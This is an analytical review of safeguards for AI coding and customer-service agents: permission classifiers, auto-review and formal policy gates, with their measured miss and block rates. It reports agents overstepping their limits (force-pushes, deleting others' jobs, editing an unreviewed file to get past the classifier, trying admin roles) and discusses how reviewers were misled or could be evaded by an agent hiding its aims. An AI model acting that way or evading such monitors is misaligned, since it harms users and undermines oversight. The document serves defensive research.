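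False alarms make it hard to judge the classifier by how often it blocks. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that a team at Gusto, a business software company, found denials in about 10% of the session transcripts it analysed. She presents this as evidence that the classifier works. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block, so most of the denials at Gusto could be false alarms.

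### Recognising the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes waiting for colleagues to review), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier counted that as approval for the new one.

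Anthropic wrote in March that it had tried to fix this by changing the prompt but had found no change that did more good than harm. A stricter reading of consent would presumably also block more actions that users had actually approved.

The November documentation requires more from the user. To clear a block, the user's message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, for example, because it doesn't say which branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing approval, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. These rules are clear, but the classifier still has to apply them correctly to ordinary conversation.

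### A harder test with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where consent is hard to judge. Claude Code received 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The simulated systems contained both permitted targets and similar forbidden ones, such as the user's own job and a colleague's job with nearly the same name. A model then judged each of the agent's 253 changes against a list of permitted targets. The model agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 changes.

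| Changes the agent attempted | Out-of-scope changes allowed | Permitted changes blocked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits in the project, not reviewed (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All (253) | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The middle row shows a gap in the design. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without review, so the classifier never checked these edits. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check.

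The simulation probably exaggerates this problem, because editing the list was the same as deleting the files. Real cloud storage is rarely a file in the project folder. But some projects control live systems through files, and the same gap could matter there.

The 70% is therefore more informative than the 81%, and it is still high. For branch cleanup, auto mode blocked only 5 of 22 out-of-scope changes, although Anthropic uses almost the same request as an example of what it should block. Ji and colleagues noticed that auto mode was more likely to block a command naming several targets than one that precisely named a single wrong target, though the mix of tasks explains part of this pattern. A reviewer that can't look up who owns a branch has little to judge by except how broad the command looks.

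Overall, the agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. The rate for service restarts rose from 43.8% to 59.4%, while the rates for the other tasks stayed level or fell slightly.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases near the limits of the user's permission. They also tested the April version. Anthropic has since replaced the default classifier model, Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5 and added a rule against commands on a shared computing cluster that reach beyond what the user named.

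### After a block

When the classifier blocks a call, the harness returns the denial to the agent as a tool result. In the March design, the denial includes an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. For the branch cleanup, the agent might delete only local branches already merged, or ask the user about the rest. Most blocks are mistakes, but this is tolerable because a false alarm usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the session.

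Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms alone should seldom reach the limit of twenty, since at a rate of 0.4%, that many would take about 5,000 harmless calls on average. Three in a row is more likely than that rate suggests, because false alarms tend to cluster. For example, if the classifier isn't told that a server belongs to the user's company, it may block every attempt to use that server. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually happen because this kind of context is missing.

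The limits offer less protection when no user is present. In March, Anthropic's harness ended unattended runs that reached a limit. According to the November documentation, the action is blocked but the agent keeps working. This prevents a false alarm from stopping a long job, but it also gives an overeager agent more attempts to find an action the classifier will allow.

### Evidence from real sessions

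In August, Anthropic published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in ordinary use. The comparison covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

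These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't mean that 6.3% of all manually approved sessions went badly wrong. Anthropic also didn't assign users to a mode at random, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work, which could explain part of the gap. The flagging could explain some of it too, because any sessions flagged for a dangerous attempt that auto mode then blocked would add to the auto mode total without adding any harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each group, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty.

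The comparison is also with manual approval as people really use it, and they approve almost everything. It therefore doesn't show that auto mode is safer than someone who reads each command.

Anthropic also described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, an agent tried to use a role with full administrative control for a job that needed only read access to billing data. In another, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. After each block, the agent found a safer way or checked with the user. These examples show that the classifier can catch such actions, but Anthropic chose them, so they can't be used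 to estimate how often it does.

In adversarial testing by an outside company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week. According to the November documentation, auto mode is the default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The main attraction is fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between them than under the previous default.

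### How OpenAI and Cursor do it

OpenAI introduced a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses the agent can reach. The other 720 needed to go outside the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three.

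Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also uses a model as the reviewer, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The reviewer is a small model that can open files before it decides, because a command such as `python script.py` may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from their own developers' sessions, together with invented dangerous cases. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that its instructions were unclear and tightened them.

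| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Calls reviewed | Most calls except reads and edits in the project | Calls that need to leave the sandbox or otherwise need approval | Calls not covered by the sandbox or an allow list |
| Agent's messages and tool results | Removed | Included, except hidden reasoning | Not stated |
| Can look things up | No, but the harness supplies some facts | Yes, but rarely does | Yes |
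| Published block rate | 0.4% of ordinary calls | About 1% of reviewed calls | About 4% of reviewed calls |
| Published miss rate for overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of invented cases | None |

The block rates don't show which reviewer is best, because each one receives different calls. A reviewer that blocked calls at random could also have Cursor's 4% rate. OpenAI's lower miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI used invented cases, which can be easier than real ones, and doesn't say how many.

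The two reviewers also differ in what they can read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can make its own read-only checks. This access could let it confirm who owns a branch, which Claude Code's classifier can't do, but it also exposes the reviewer to the persuasion and planted text that Anthropic wanted to keep out. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, though they don't say whether such text was the cause.

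More context can't help if the relevant fact isn't there, as with most of the violations in the permission tests by Yang and colleagues.

Codex also limits retries. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, counting only denials within a single turn, while Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks covers the whole session. Users can override a denial for one exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse again. Cursor interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of conversations in this mode.

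### Shared blind spots

A second model may make the same mistake as the first. Ji and colleagues ran their agent on Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had named as the classifier model the month before. If a model takes "the stale jobs" to include a colleague's jobs, a copy of it may well approve the command for the same reason. Ji and colleagues didn't try a different classifier, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the 70% this explains.

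A different model might help, but it wouldn't necessarily be independent of the agent. When GPT and Gemini reviewed each other's code in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, both were still overconfident. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions. That is a reason to use a strong reviewer, but even a strong reviewer might make the same mistakes as the agent.

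Anthropic's 52 test cases were actions its agent had attempted, so the 17% already reflects some of the blind spots that the agent and classifier share. Invented cases may miss these blind spots, because their author has to recognise a danger before writing a case about it.

Automatic review is weaker still against an agent that hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

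### What people stop deciding

Approval prompts also tell users what the agent is doing. Without them, a user may not learn until the end that the agent chose an approach they would have rejected. The classifier isn't meant to prevent this, because it checks whether an action is dangerous and whether it is authorised, not whether it is a good idea.

But keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. At points where more than one choice was reasonable, the experimenters randomly assigned the agent an option to favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

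The trial was about analytical choices, not permission to run commands, and following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. It still complicates the argument for manual approval, because a person who approves each step may be adopting the agent's judgement without noticing. Fewer prompts may increase this risk if users stop following the work, or reduce it if they spend the time saved on the few decisions that matter.

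### Where manual review still makes sense

In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand.

Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already keep manual review for a small number of actions that affect others or are hard to take back. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads every code review before it goes to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

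Even a good classifier will eventually miss something if an agent makes enough dangerous attempts. With a miss rate of 17% and independent errors, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous calls gets through is $1 - 0.83^{10}$, or 84%. Anthropic makes the same point about any probabilistic defence, and puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can access.

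## How is a rule turned into something the agent cannot override?

A constraint policy can block actions that a permission classifier might miss, but only where someone can write the limit as a precise condition, and writing the right conditions is hard.

### A rule that exists only in the prompt

The simplest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow such rules on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline that each have a written policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 92% and 71%.

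The models did worse when customers pushed against the rules. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 shop tasks in which the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids, and Claude followed the policy in only four. In one example, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude tried to send the money to PayPal.

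### One refund rule in three versions

Suppose a company wants its agent to issue a refund only after verifying the customer's identity. If the rule is written in prose, the model has to decide what counts as verification, how long it stays valid and whether it applies to the account in question.

The company could instead write a condition on the refund call itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing such conditions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts calls between agents and their tools and checks each one against Cedar rules. The gateway blocks calls by default and allows one only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. In one AWS example, an agent may process only refunds below $500.

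The gateway can check the refund amount because the call contains it, but the call doesn't show whether anyone verified the customer. A developer could add a field for this, but if the agent fills in the field, the rule checks only the agent's claim.

The identity rule therefore needs a condition on the order of calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on a language whose rules can look back at what the agent has already done. In simplified notation, the company's rules might be:

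```
permit issue_refund(account, amount)
    when amount < 500

forbid issue_refund(account, amount)
    unless verify_identity(account) returned "verified"
    within the past 15 minutes
```

The rule requires a successful result, so a failed attempt to verify the customer doesn't count. It also requires the same account in both calls, so a customer can't verify one account and get a refund on another. The time limit stops an old check from covering a new request. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the same three conditions in a rule for bank transfers.

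It also matters that the identity rule is a "forbid". If the developer wrote it as a second "permit", a $400 refund to an unverified customer would go through, because matching the first permit is enough. Each rule would still look correct when read on its own.

Rules about history can also limit totals. One of AWS's examples blocks a transfer if it would bring the amount moved in the past 12 hours above $50,000, even if each transfer is small. But Dogwood examines only the current session, so it can't cap what a customer moves across several sessions.

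### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The condition is a small program that examines the request and the trajectory. When a rule is broken, the response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or have the model review its plan. A rule can therefore set off a human checkpoint or a reflection loop, in which case the safeguard is no more reliable than that person or model.

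Wang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of agent. For a coding agent, they wrote 25 rules to cover 750 risky instructions. The agent ran code for 422 of the instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of those runs. In 58 of the 89 unflagged runs, the agent had written code without the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those 58 runs, the share flagged was 91%, in line with the paper's claim of more than 90%.

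One of the experimenters inspected the flagged runs and judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. All the instructions were meant to be risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The test of a household robot agent was fairer because it included safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allowed pouring only onto approved objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. In another test, a driving agent obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios.

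Checking a condition took about one to three milliseconds, while an average run took 10 to 25 seconds. Waiting for an answer from a user or a model adds to that time.

### Agent-C: checking the order while the model writes the call

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C for rules about sequences. It translates each rule into formal logic. The identity rule becomes a statement about the times $t$ and $t'$ of two calls:

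$$\forall t:\ \text{Refund}(t) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{Verified}(t') \wedge \text{SameCustomer}(t, t')$$

Every refund must follow a successful identity check for the same customer. When the model proposes a call, the harness adds it to the record of past calls and runs a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The solver looks for a continuation of the record that would satisfy the rules. If the agent's first call is a refund, no such continuation exists, because any identity check would come after the refund, so the harness discards the call.

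With an open model, Agent-C can intervene during generation. It checks the type of each argument as the model writes it, runs the solver once the call is complete, and rewinds the model to the start of the call if the solver rejects it. Commercial models don't allow that much control, so Agent-C prompts them again instead. In a test with a small open model, rewinding used 40% to 54% fewer output tokens than prompting again. If the model keeps proposing forbidden calls, the harness runs none of them and eventually returns an error message to the model.

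Agent-C can also look up facts that aren't in the conversation. For the PayPal request, it compares the proposed payment method with the one in the order record, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by misstating how the customer paid.

The main comparison used Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. One alternative was DynaGuard, a small model that checks calls against the policy in English.

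| Safeguard | Policy kept, shop / airline | Task completed within policy, shop / airline | Average time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 38% / 35% | 26% / 17% | 333 seconds |
| DynaGuard | 77% / 69% | 10% / 17% | 494 seconds |
| AgentSpec | 84% / 79% | 37% / 39% | 409 seconds |
| Agent-C | 100% / 100% | 53% / 36% | 480 seconds |

AgentSpec is deterministic too, so its violations probably come from limits that its rules didn't capture. Kamath and colleagues wrote those rules, and AgentSpec's designers might have written better ones. Runs with AgentSpec took 76 seconds longer than unprotected ones. Its checks take only milliseconds, so most of the extra time was probably the agent continuing to work after a refusal.

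Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also followed the policy in every run with Agent-C, including the adversarial ones. Their task completion rates rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

### What 100% conformance guarantees

A proof supports the 100% result. It shows that if the record of calls satisfies the formal rules, it will still satisfy them after any further call that Agent-C allows. The experiment confirms that the software behaves as the proof predicts. Neither the proof nor the experiment shows that the formal rules match what the company wanted.

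The shop's policy allows a refund to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues call their formal version of this rule a faithful translation, but it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless another rule or the refund tool checks this, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still score 100%.

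The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the shop's data between the check and the call. If a colleague cancels an order in that moment, the agent may act on a condition that is no longer true.

A gate can prevent a step but can't make the agent take one. Agent-C has rules about what must happen later, such as closing a file after opening it. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, the harness can detect this but can't force the model to close it. The run then ends with an error, and the proof about complete runs doesn't cover it.

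### VeriGuard: proving that the policy code is correct

Someone could also make a mistake in the code that enforces a rule. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to prevent this by checking the code before the agent starts work. A model turns a written request into a policy function, which returns "allow" or "deny", and a set of formal conditions that the function must meet. Another step finds ambiguities and puts questions to the user. The system then tests the function and passes it to a program verifier, which tries to prove

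$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function $p$ runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ will hold afterwards. For refunds, $C_{\text{post}}$ could require the answer "deny" whenever the input `verified` is false. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the code.

The proof covers the function but not its inputs, so the safeguard is only as reliable as the model that supplies them. This separate model reads the agent's data while the agent works and fills in values such as `verified`. If it wrongly enters "true", perhaps because a planted message claims that the check has taken place, the function will allow the refund.

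Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against prompt injections and other attacks. They compared it with a guard model that received the same information and judged directly whether an action broke the policy.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Tasks completed: no defence / guard model / VeriGuard |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 42% / 40% / 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 57% / 52% / 67% |
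| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 43% / 45% / 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 89% / 68% / 85% |

VeriGuard and the guard model both stopped every attack, but agents finished more of their legitimate work with VeriGuard. In a breakdown by component, attack success had reached zero before the formal verification step, so the results don't show that verification made the agents safer, though it may protect against rarer bugs than this benchmark contains.

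The harness must also act on the verdict. In one variant, VeriGuard only reported the broken rule to the agent and prompted it to make a new plan. About 12% of attacks then succeeded, compared with none when VeriGuard also blocked the offending tool call.

### Tether: when the same command becomes forbidden

Refund tools have clear names and arguments, but the effect of a shell command can depend on the scripts it runs and on earlier commands. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, illustrate this with an agent that may read a company's server inventory but must not send it outside:

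1. The agent uploads a harmless report to an external site.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It runs the upload command from step 1 again.

The two upload commands are identical, but the harness should allow the first and deny the second. Tether does this by attaching labels such as "public" and "sensitive" to files. When the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report takes on the inventory's "sensitive" label, and Tether's policy lets only public files leave. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate copies.

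To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic. It classifies the command's behavior into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

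Sistla and colleagues compare this design with Cedar and Dogwood:

| | Cedar | Dogwood | Tether |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What a rule can use | The proposed call | The call and earlier calls | Observed effects and labels on files |
| Data copied through several files | Not tracked | Tracked for a fixed number of copies | Tracked for any number of copies |
| What formal checks cover | Single actions | No proofs about whole runs | Runs of any length |

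This is a comparison of features. Sistla and colleagues didn't run Cedar on their tests, and they couldn't run Dogwood because its sandbox doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs. Cedar and Dogwood may be enough for a company whose refund agent has a few well-defined tools.

Here, "verified" means that Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, such as that secret data never enters the agent's context. A model helped write the proofs, and Lean, a proof-checking language, checked them. The proofs apply to the 11 kinds of action, so they assume that Tether has correctly identified what a command did. In an early round of testing, an attacking agent got past Tether in 40% of attempts, partly because the software missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, the rate fell to zero.

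Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. For comparison, they ran Claude Code's auto mode, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Safeguard | Attacks stopped, out of 344 | Ordinary runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (92%) | 155 (9.7%) |
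| Auto mode, with Tether's policy | 307 (89%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed more attacks after receiving the policy because it applied the list of approved hosts inconsistently. A rule in the reviewer's prompt therefore has the same weakness as a rule in the agent's prompt.

The comparison favours Tether in two ways. It includes only runs in which Tether can observe and model every action, which excludes runs with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it might miss some attacks in a new set.

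Most of Tether's false alarms came from edits to protected system files. The task hadn't asked for these edits, and some users would want them blocked. Another 17 false alarms came from reads of sensitive files, for example during a search across every folder. Tether can't determine whether the agent used what the search opened, so it treats the contents as used and blocks later actions. Tracing also slowed the experiments significantly, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing the tracing program with a faster one.

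### Turning a policy document into formal rules

Most companies have already written their rules in prose, so someone has to translate them. AWS offers a service that uses a model to do this. It splits a document into individual rules, sets aside those it can't express, translates the rest and checks the results with a compiler. If the compiler rejects a rule, the model tries again.

The compiler can confirm that a rule is well formed and uses the names of real tools. It can't detect a valid rule with the wrong meaning. AWS gives several ways this can happen:

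- "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account.
- A cap on money "transferred" could count every attempt or only the transfers that succeeded.
- A limit of $2,500 becomes the number 2500, so it would mean $25 if the tool counts in cents.

A model can also generalise badly from examples. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec, and these caught 87% of risky code. They missed some of the rest because a rule protected only the files named in the examples. For the household robot, o1 turned a request to avoid unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering plants. For driving in fog or rain, it limited the car's speed only in the fast lane.

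Kamath and colleagues had better results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy for Agent-C, and a small agent then got the same score on 115 tasks as with the handwritten rules. But that was one policy, and two sets of rules with the same score on those tasks can still differ on others.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), describes this step as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations had the right meaning. The models had to translate into a language for describing whole planning problems, which is probably harder than translating one refund rule. The figures are therefore a reason for caution, but they don't estimate how accurate tools like AWS's are.

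In most of these systems, a person makes the final check. AWS shows each formal rule beside its original sentence and leaves the document's owner to judge whether they match. Miculicich and colleagues also say that VeriGuard's proofs depend on the user confirming the conditions. If no user is available, VeriGuard has a model choose the most plausible reading, so the proof may cover conditions the user did not intend.

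Reviewing rules should be easier than approving commands, because there are fewer rules and nobody is waiting for the agent to continue. But the reviewer has to understand both the business and the formal language. To test a rule, the reviewer could list refunds that should and shouldn't go through and check whether the rule allows each one. Cedar's policy engine has a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, which lets a company see what a new rule would have blocked in real use.

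### Where formal rules run out

Dantas and colleagues find that checking agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. None of the approaches they reviewed formally guarantees that a whole task will be safe. They rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low, because each depends on one or two narrow studies.

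Tether, which came out after the survey, partly overcomes that limit because its seven proofs apply to runs of any length. But each proof guarantees only that a particular thing won't happen, such as secret data reaching an outside host, so a run can meet all seven guarantees and still give the customer the wrong refund.

Even with perfect proofs, a rule needs a condition that software can test, and many instructions don't contain one. AWS gives the example of telling agents to act in the customer's best financial interest. The request to "clean up old branches" has the same problem, because no formal language can recover what the user meant by "old". Someone has to supply a definition, such as no changes for 90 days, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

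Rules also miss actions that their authors didn't foresee. Denying everything by default solves this for an agent with five tools, since the company can decide what each one may do. It is much less practical for a coding agent, which may need thousands of commands. Tether's benchmark policy therefore allows whatever no rule forbids. Judging commands by their effects makes that default safer, but an agent that writes malicious code into a file it may edit breaks no rule about where data can go. By Sistla and colleagues' count, 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other would need a model to inspect the content.

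Finally, a rule can be enforced correctly but rely on false information. In τ-bench, the agent may identify a customer by email address alone, so an impostor who knows the address can pass the check and get a refund that conforms to the policy. Some of the shop's and airline's rules also require the customer's explicit consent, and Kamath and colleagues added a tool to record it. As described, the tool only makes a record, so an agent could satisfy the rule by calling it without asking the customer. A stronger design would have the harness collect approval directly from the customer, so that the agent couldn't supply it.

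## When does blocking an action help the agent finish its task?

A rule can correctly block an action and still leave the agent unable to finish its task. Developers therefore usually expect enforcement to make agents less useful, and it often does. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a strict gate cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4% but reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate kept task success at 24.3% but let 3.2% of attacks succeed.

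Safeguards can also require more computation. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave agents doing customer service tasks a planning step and a model that reviewed each action. The agents' success rate changed by less than four percentage points, but they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Blocking can raise the success rate, though, when the forbidden action would have ruined the task.

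### Tools that carry out forbidden requests

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's cancellation tool checks only that a reservation exists before cancelling it. Under the airline's policy, a cancellation also depends on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If the agent cancels a booking that it shouldn't, the tool still reports success and the agent tells the customer that the booking is cancelled. In 78% of its failures, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

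The benchmark scores each run by the final state of the database, so one forbidden change can fail the whole task. A gate that stops the change keeps the database intact and gives the agent an error to respond to. Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates, each a short program that reads the database before a change:

- The cancellation gate rejects cancellations that the policy doesn't allow.
- The baggage gate rejects updates that remove bags or charge for the wrong number of them.
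- The passenger gate rejects changes to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate rejects changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

| Model | Success without gates | Success with gates | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% | +12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% | +12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
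| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% | +10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The agent also became more consistent. In the first experiment, the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini solved in all five runs rose from 8% without gates to 26% with them.

The second experiment used new random seeds, so the gain for GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be luck in the sampling. But it used the same 50 tasks, and Reddy and colleagues haven't tested their choice of gates on new ones. They also haven't repeated the GPT-5.2 experiment, and the interval for its effect almost reaches zero.

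### Which tasks improved

A gate can change a run only if it rejects something. With GPT-4o-mini, at least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, from 46.7% to 51.7%. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the total:

$$\frac{26}{50}\times 19.2 + \frac{24}{50}\times 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4$$

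The gates can't have caused the 2.4 points, because they rejected nothing on those tasks. Chance could easily explain those points, since the 95% interval for the 5.0-point rise runs from −5.0 to 14.2. About 10 points is therefore a fairer estimate of the gates' effect.

The same gates could help one company much more than another, because their total effect is roughly the share of tasks on which they fire multiplied by the gain on those tasks. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues selected for having many violations. A developer whose agent rarely attempts a forbidden change should expect a much smaller benefit.

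With GPT-5.2, gates fired on 18 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. On the other 32 tasks, it fell from 76.9% to 74.4%. The 18 tasks produced 30 more successes, although gates rejected a call in only 43 runs. If the gates caused the whole gain, they turned about 70% of those runs from failure to success, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o-mini (25 of 83). A stronger model may recover better from a block, but luck probably contributed too.

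### Auditing each gate

A deterministic gate can be consistently wrong. Reddy and colleagues checked how often their gates were wrong by comparing the rejected calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided the call. They also removed one gate at a time from a set of five, which included an extra gate for basic-economy tickets.

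| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Change in success when removed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read-first | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation gate worked well because the database holds the facts that decide whether a cancellation is allowed. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The baggage gate, by contrast, rejected 40 updates that the reference solutions make. Its code probably misstated the baggage rule, so it blocked changes that customers were entitled to.

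Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the 12.4-point gain in success. That gate made half the rejections, all of them correct, but removing it lowered success by only two points. Other gates may have stopped some of the same cancellations, and chance could produce differences of this size. Removing the passenger gate raised success, although that gate never made a wrong rejection. A precise gate may still be worth keeping to enforce the policy, but precision alone doesn't show that it helps the agent finish its task.

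Developers can look for rules that block useful actions before putting them into use. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) replays each new rule over recorded runs of an unprotected agent and counts how often it would have rejected calls in successful runs. In one example, a telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. A model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. In the replay, the rule rejected 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. A replay needs no new model calls, but it can't show how an agent would respond to a block.

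### Where blocking adds little

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates where they expected no benefit. The tools in τ²-bench's shop already reject many forbidden requests. For example, the cancellation tool returns an error if an order is no longer pending. The gates mostly repeated the tools' own checks, and the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with the gates and 40 without. The difference could be chance, though a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On a second benchmark, which tests whether models call functions correctly, the gate never triggered in 200 tasks.

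Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast when a model extracted the rules from the policies. The success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on retail tasks, but neither change was statistically significant. The gate did significantly improve the chance of succeeding two, three or four times in a row on airline tasks.

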